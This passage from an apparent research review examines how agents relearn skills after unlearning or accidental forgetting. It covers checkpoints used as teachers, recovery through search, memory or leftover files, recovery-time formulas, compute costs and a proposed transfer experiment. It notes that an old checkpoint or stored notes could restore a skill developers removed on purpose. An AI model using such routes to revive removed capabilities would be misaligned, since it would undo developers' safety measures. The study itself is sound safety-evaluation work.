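Saved versions of an agent can also be used to repair forgetting. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, saving a version every five updates until they had 100. The final version answered 2,808 of the test questions correctly, but 4,553 had each been answered correctly by at least three of the saved versions. The researchers found similar gaps when they trained agents for mathematics with a code interpreter, online shopping, science experiments and household chores.

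"At least three" of 100 versions is a threshold that chance could easily meet. If each version had an independent 5% chance of answering a question correctly, three or more would do so 88% of the time without any of them having learned the answer. Neighbouring versions resemble each other, so their answers aren't independent, but small differences in the weights can still change an uncertain answer. A question would be better evidence of forgetting if many successive versions answered it correctly and later ones kept getting it wrong.

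Bian and colleagues used the old versions as teachers for the best version, the student. As the student changed, they repeatedly chose as its teacher the version that solved the most questions the student was currently failing. The student attempted training questions, and where the teacher succeeded more often, they trained the student on its own failed attempts to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each next word. A less accurate version could be a good teacher. In one run, the version from update 250 scored 52.75% overall and solved 78 of the questions that the student still failed at its best, while the most accurate version scored 54.9% and solved only 57 of them.

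In that run, which used a four-billion-parameter model and 2,000 questions, the student regained 60 questions after 20 updates and lost 45 others, raising its accuracy from 55.25% to 56.0%. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time, and Bian and colleagues had picked the update with the best score on these same questions. Some earlier version had solved each of the 60 regained questions. This fits with recovery, but with 100 earlier versions, we would expect few solvable questions to have remained unsolved by all of them.

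The results are stronger on separate test questions, where average accuracy rose by 2.8, 7.4 and 2.6 points for three models. Some of this gain may be new learning, since the student also received extra training. The repair also did some harm. In ALFWorld, success in heating tasks fell from 96% to 92%, although overall success rose from 88.5% to 91.0%.

Bian and colleagues describe how many attempts their method requires. If one in ten of the student's attempts passes their filters, each attempt kept for training requires 20 in total, ten by the student and ten by the teacher. They must also test every saved version to choose a teacher. The number of attempts doesn't measure relearning by practice, because the teacher's probabilities guide every word, while practice gives a reward only at the end of an attempt.

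This experiment is relevant to developers who remove a skill on purpose. An older version of the agent still has the skill, and anyone who obtains that version could use it to teach the skill to the unlearned agent.

### One unit for all the experiments

In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, behaviour disappeared well before ability did, the same order as in the deleted-grammar experiment with a small language model. Song and colleagues' partial recovery is compatible with that order but doesn't establish it. The software agent seems to have lost some behaviour and some ability at the same time.

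The speed of forgetting is hard to compare because training updates can involve very different amounts of experience. Each update of Liu and colleagues' agent used 128 attempts of up to 100 turns. The 150 updates between their two tests therefore used 19,200 attempts and at most 1.92 million environment steps, not counting attempts the system discarded. Qiu and colleagues' supervised training used stored examples, so the eight updates that wiped out the old skills involved no environment steps. Reporting the actual number of steps would take little effort, since the software already counts turns to enforce its limits.

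| Study | What the model lost | On purpose? | How it regained anything | Reported cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Wang | Particular routes through household and shopping tasks | Yes | No retraining after GiRPO | None |
| Song and colleagues | Answers to questions about Python | Yes | Training on the correct answers, or coaching with weight updates | A curve over coaching rounds, without a count to a threshold |
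| Qiu and colleagues | Workflows for earlier families of skills | No | The skill's name in the request | No training |
| Liu and colleagues | Some retired software repairs | No | Tests with frozen weights only | None |
| Bian and colleagues | Questions and tasks that earlier versions had solved | No | Further training with earlier versions as teachers | Updates and a formula for the number of attempts |

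## What changes when the task is open-ended

Repairing software and researching a question on the web are open-ended tasks: nobody can list their states in advance, and an agent can succeed by many routes. A relearning test built for a gridworld makes six assumptions that may fail there:

- The tester can list the target's states.
- The tester knows the reward.
- The agent's knowledge came mainly from the training that unlearning tries to undo.
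- Episodes reset.
- One step costs about as much as another.
- The agent can recover only through its weights.

### Games as a middle ground

Some of these assumptions fail in games, and the rest hold. In Crafter, a survival game described in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), an agent gathers resources, fights creatures and makes tools until it can mine a diamond. It sees only part of the map, and every episode has a new map, so it can't memorise a route. But the reward is known, resetting the game takes no effort, and steps take almost no time.

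Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, rewards the agent the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode. *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2026) describes an agent that passed a return of 10 in under 50 million environment steps and reached 15 within 150 million. PQN, a strong existing algorithm, took about twice as long to reach 10 and over 200 million steps to reach 15. If an unlearned agent gets back to 10 after 40 million steps, its savings are about 0.2 when the fresh agent uses Anand and Precup's algorithm and about 0.6 when it uses PQN. A tester can therefore take the fresh agent's step count from a published learning curve only if both agents use the same algorithm.

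The closest thing to a relearning test in such games involves accidental forgetting. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) started with a network that had learned NetHack, a dungeon game with random layouts, by imitating 115 billion recorded moves of a rule-based program. The network scored over 5,000 points. When they trained it further on the same game by reinforcement learning, its score dropped and did not recover. The agent rarely got past the first level, so it had little practice on later levels while training changed the weights it needed there. When they added a penalty for departing from the old policy's choices, the agent scored over 10,000 points.

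In a second game, Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first learned to play from Room 7 onwards and then had to play from the start. Its success rate in Room 7 fell while it was learning the earlier rooms. After about 20 million steps it began to reach Room 7 again and improved there, but never regained its old success rate. It spent most of those 20 million steps learning to get to Room 7. A tester should report steps inside Room 7 separately from the total, or start some episodes there.

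### States that nobody can list

The decremental method averages its loss over the target's states, which is easy with 21 squares. A Craftax-Classic agent sees a 7-by-9 window of squares. If each square could show any of the 18 textures in Crafter's landscape, there would be about $18^{63}\approx 10^{79}$ views, before counting health and tools. Most of these could never occur, but the rest are too many to list, so the developer has to work from a sample. The agent may keep the skill in situations the sample missed.

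Saved games are a practical way to test this. Wołczyk and colleagues measured how well their agents played NetHack's fourth level by starting 200 episodes from saved games, each from the point where the rule-based program first entered that level. A tester could use half of these saved games for unlearning and keep the other half for the relearning test.

It may be easier to define the target as an event that a program can detect in any state, such as making a stone pickaxe. But skills depend on one another. In Crafter, the agent needs a table, wood and stone to make the pickaxe, and needs the pickaxe to collect iron. If it forgets how to make the pickaxe, it cannot collect iron either, even if collecting iron is a retained task. An agent that has forgotten only how to build a table will seem to have forgotten both skills. Starting some episodes with the table and materials in place would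 show which skill is missing.

### A reward that someone has to supply

In the gridworld test, the agent relearns with the original reward, but an agent that tidies a customer's spreadsheet may get no reward beyond the customer's next message. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that training servers usually can't reach the environments where people use the models, and calls it impractical to build a checkable reward for every new use.

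A reward that the tester can compute may also fail to track the skill. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) shows a training run in which the reward kept rising while the success rate stayed low or flat. If the recovery threshold were a level of reward, this agent could count as having relearned a task it still couldn't do. The tester should train the agent on one measure and judge recovery by another, such as hidden tests or human ratings of a sample of finished work.

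The choice of reward also affects the number of steps needed to relearn, because agents usually learn faster when rewarded for partial progress than when rewarded only for success. If the concern is an attacker, the tester can try a fixed list of rewards, as with learning rates, and report the fastest recovery.

### Skill from before the training

A gridworld agent learns everything about grid 1 through reinforcement learning. A language model has already been trained on text about computers, shops and kitchens before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning may teach it little more than to use that knowledge. In the skill-address experiment, for instance, the original model could already write roughly 70% of the workflows when given the skills' names and fields. Undoing the reinforcement learning can't remove knowledge the model already had.

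Pretraining also makes the fresh agent almost useless as a comparison. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* reports that reinforcement learning hardly converged on a pretrained model without supervised training first, because the model's attempts scored too low to learn from. A network with random weights would surely do worse. Suppose it fails to learn the target in 10 million steps, while the unlearned agent needs 60,000. The savings are above 99.4%, but they would be about as high for any agent built on a capable pretrained model, whether or not it had been trained on the target before.

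The model from just before reinforcement learning is a better reference, since it has the pretraining but not the later practice. Comparing the unlearned agent with it shows how much of that practice the agent has kept, but not whether unlearning removed anything the model had learned from text. For that, the tester needs a skill that no text describes.

### Worlds that don't reset

The gridworld program puts the agent back in the bottom left corner after each run, but an agent that has emailed a customer can't take the email back and try again. This matters for learning as well as for safety, because GRPO needs several attempts at the same task. A lone attempt always has an advantage of zero. *CLaaS* (2026), a system for training agents while people use them, is designed to learn from single attempts.

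A developer can copy an environment that is software. Cursor trains Composer, the agent in its code editor, in resettable virtual machines, according to Daily Dose of DS, an online course. Cursor acknowledges that the computer is much easier to simulate than its user. For a task that depends on people, the tester may have to do without resets. The tester can then replace the return of an episode with a moving average of reward over the last 1,000 steps in the target. Each agent will also meet different tasks, so the tester should use more agents and assign the streams of tasks to them at random.

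### Ways back around the weights

An agent can recover forgotten material without relearning it. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a language model forget the contents of certain books, which lowered its score on questions about them from 37.9 to 9.7. With tools such as web search, it scored 29.8. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that deleting a record from a running agent's memory didn't reduce leaks at all, because the agent's summaries and plans still contained the information. In the controlled benchmark in *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026), undefended agents rebuilt a withdrawn skill from leftover files and transcripts in all 88 test episodes. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a memory store raised scores on the forgotten material for five of six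 models. This result is harder to interpret because a caption states that the store had no record of the forgotten author, so the models may not have simply looked up the answers.

To measure what is left in the weights, a tester should clear the agent's memory, files and notes, disable search, and then restore these one at a time. An agent that writes down why an attempt failed and reads this before the next one can improve while its weights stay fixed, so the number of recovery steps will reflect learning from notes as well as from weight updates. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) recommends studying context and weight updates together, which makes sense for judging the deployed agent. Wiping the notes after every episode would isolate the effect of the weights.

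### How long forgetting lasts

If an agent's weights are frozen after release, recovery steps measure how much training someone would have to arrange for the agent to relearn the target. If the agent keeps learning in use, its users provide that training, and recovery steps determine how long the forgetting lasts.

Let $N$ be the recovery steps, $C$ the number of copies that pool their experience, $v$ the steps each copy takes per second, and $q$ the share of those steps that involve the target. The time to recovery is roughly

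$$t=\frac{N}{C\,v\,q}.$$

Suppose an unlearned agent needs 60,000 steps to relearn the target. A thousand copies, each taking one step a second in the target, together take that many steps in a minute. If only one step in a thousand involves the target, they need 16 hours and 40 minutes.

The formula treats pooled experience as if one agent had collected it in sequence, which can be badly wrong. In March 2026, Cursor described how it trains Composer on its users' interactions and can release a new version every five hours. In five hours, the thousand copies take 18 million steps, but they all act on the same old weights. A relearning test of 60,000 steps might include 60 rounds of updates, each improving the experience collected in the next. If every release contained one such round, recovery would take 60 releases, or twelve and a half days. Testers should therefore report how many times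 the agent's policy changed during relearning as well as the number of steps.

Recovery also depends on whether the current reward favours the target skill. An agent that gets no reward for the skill may never relearn it directly, though training on other tasks could still help it recover. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), training on one environment improved performance there by 3–29%, and performance in the others held steady or improved. Such spillover is useful for retained tasks, but it might also revive a skill that the developer had removed.

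Freezing the weights would prevent all of this, but it would also stop the agent from adapting. *Forager* (2026) describes a world where an agent gathers mushrooms and the valuable kinds change from time to time. The researchers froze agents trained with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, after 5 million steps and found that the agents relied on continued learning. A developer who wants an agent to keep adapting could instead repeat the unlearning before the target is due to return.

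However, repeated unlearning may get harder. In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent repeatedly trained on a small maze until it solved it 80% of the time, then on an empty grid until it solved the maze at most 10% of the time. It relearned the maze every time. In six runs, forgetting took longer as training went on, while in others it took about as long each time. Here too, the forgetting was a side effect of other training, so deliberate unlearning might behave differently.

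Some agents learn during a task. The method in *No Time Like the Present* (2026) updates a language model's weights within an episode. Evaluating such an agent with learning switched off would measure a different agent from the one in use. A tester could evaluate it with learning on and with learning off, reloading the saved weights before each episode.

### Steps, tokens, hours and money

The number of steps is a poor measure of time when one step is a move in a simulation and another is a command that runs a program's whole test suite. The table shows how long a single run of 60,000 environment steps takes.

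| Setting | Published speed | Time for 60,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax on one RTX 4090 graphics card | A billion steps in an hour | 0.2 seconds |
| CrafText on a Tesla V100 | 9,100 steps per second | 7 seconds |
| Pokémon Emerald | 1.3 million steps in 6 hours | 17 minutes |
| A person playing Craftax | 5 steps per second | 3.3 hours |
| A coding agent, assuming 50 steps per task | 6.7 to 17.7 minutes per task | 134 to 354 hours |

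The figures for Craftax come from *Craftax* (2024), which introduced the full game and Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. *CrafText Benchmark* (2025) adds written instructions to the game. With an agent choosing random moves in 1,024 simultaneous copies on the same kind of graphics card, speed fell from about 44,630 steps per second in Craftax-Classic to 9,100 in CrafText. The Pokémon speed is from *ASH* (2026), which also had the final version of a trained agent replay the game from the beginning. This version reached the milestones faster than the agent had during training, so it had kept its early skills.

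The times for coding agents come from *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, which also gives average costs of $0.44 to $4.14 per task. At 50 steps per task, 60,000 steps would cost about $530 to $5,000, not counting the cost of updating the weights. Running many copies at once reduces the time but not the cost.

Tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, measure the work in each step more closely, but they vary a lot. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents use about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question, and that the most expensive runs on a problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites two runs with the same prompt that differed by a factor of 30. In its own experiments, replacing a full task description with a plain summary raised token use by 29.7% and the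 number of turns to success by 16.4%. Every agent in a relearning test should therefore get exactly the same task descriptions.

Token counts aren't a reliable guide to cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a case in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing context. Turn counts can also mislead, because an agent that can issue five tool calls in one turn may need fewer turns without doing less work. Hours and money, reported with the date because prices change, are more useful than environment steps for judging whether someone could afford to restore a skill.

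### Whether results from small agents carry over

One reason to expect results from gridworld agents to carry over to language models is that both store many skills in shared weights and adjust them by gradient updates, so training on one skill can damage another. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between a model before and after fine-tuning, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. This held for large language models and for a three-layer network that classified small images. Wołczyk and colleagues found the same kind of forgetting in two-state problems, gridworlds and NetHack. Liu and colleagues found it in software repair, where the share of retired tasks that the smaller agent solved in all four attempts fell from about 87% to 70%.

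Gridworlds also raise some of the difficulties that one might expect only in open-ended tasks, since general skill already defeats the retraining baseline there.

Pretraining is the strongest reason to doubt that gridworld results apply to open-ended tasks, because no gridworld agent has anything like it. Wołczyk and colleagues didn't test models with more than a billion parameters. Other results cover forgetting in larger models, but how fast a model forgets doesn't determine how fast it relearns.

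The other reason is that an open-ended task has many solutions. Wołczyk and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm that could already do the last two stages of a four-stage task. While it learned the first two stages, it forgot the last two. Over the whole task, it did no better than an arm trained from scratch, so its savings were close to zero. When it relearned how to push an object around a wall, it still gave the old policy's actions a lower probability than before, so it had evidently found a new solution. A recovered return may therefore be weak evidence that the old knowledge survived, especially in an open-ended task, which has many more new solutions to find. The tester can check by measuring the probability that the relearned agent assigns to the original agent's recorded actions.

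It seems reasonable to expect the causes of forgetting to carry over to open-ended tasks, but not the step counts. It is less clear whether a method that slows relearning in a gridworld also does so in a large agent, and this question matters more to developers.

### An experiment to test the transfer

One could answer this by giving the same puzzle to agents in a gridworld, in a modified Craftax-Classic and in a text world for language models. In each, the agent must use three of eight objects at a workbench in the right order to make a key. There are 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible orders, and the program picks the right one at random, so an agent can't get it from pretraining or general skill. An agent that has never seen the answer and never repeats a wrong guess needs about 168 tries on average.

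Each original agent learns ten recipes for keys of different colours, and the experimenter picks one at random as the target. A never-exposed agent learns only the other nine. The experimenter then applies four unlearning methods that work in all three settings: reversing the reward for the target, training with a false recipe, gradient ascent on recorded successes, and further practice on only the other nine recipes. After clearing all notes and memory, the experimenter retrains every agent on the target and divides the unlearned agents' median recovery steps by the never-exposed agents' median.

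If gridworld results carry over, the four methods should rank in the same order in every setting, even if the ratios differ. Four methods can be ranked in 24 ways, so the rankings in two settings would match by chance about 4% of the time, and in all three about 0.2%. If the order changed only for language models, the experimenter could run a randomly initialised network in the text world to test whether pretraining was the cause.

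Further versions of the task could relax one assumption at a time. Adding a second recipe for the same key would test the effect of having more than one route to it, and making objects disappear permanently after use would remove the reset. Letting the agent keep its notes would give it a way to recover the unlearned behavior without changing its weights.

The Craftax-Classic part would take only about 21 hours on one graphics card at the speed published for Craftax. With 20 original and 20 never-exposed agents, it needs 40 training runs and 100 relearning runs of 150 million steps each, or 21 billion steps in total. A hundred language-model runs of 60,000 steps would cost at least $53,000 at the coding-agent prices above. A short text puzzle should cost much less per step, but the experimenter might still have to start with five agents per method.
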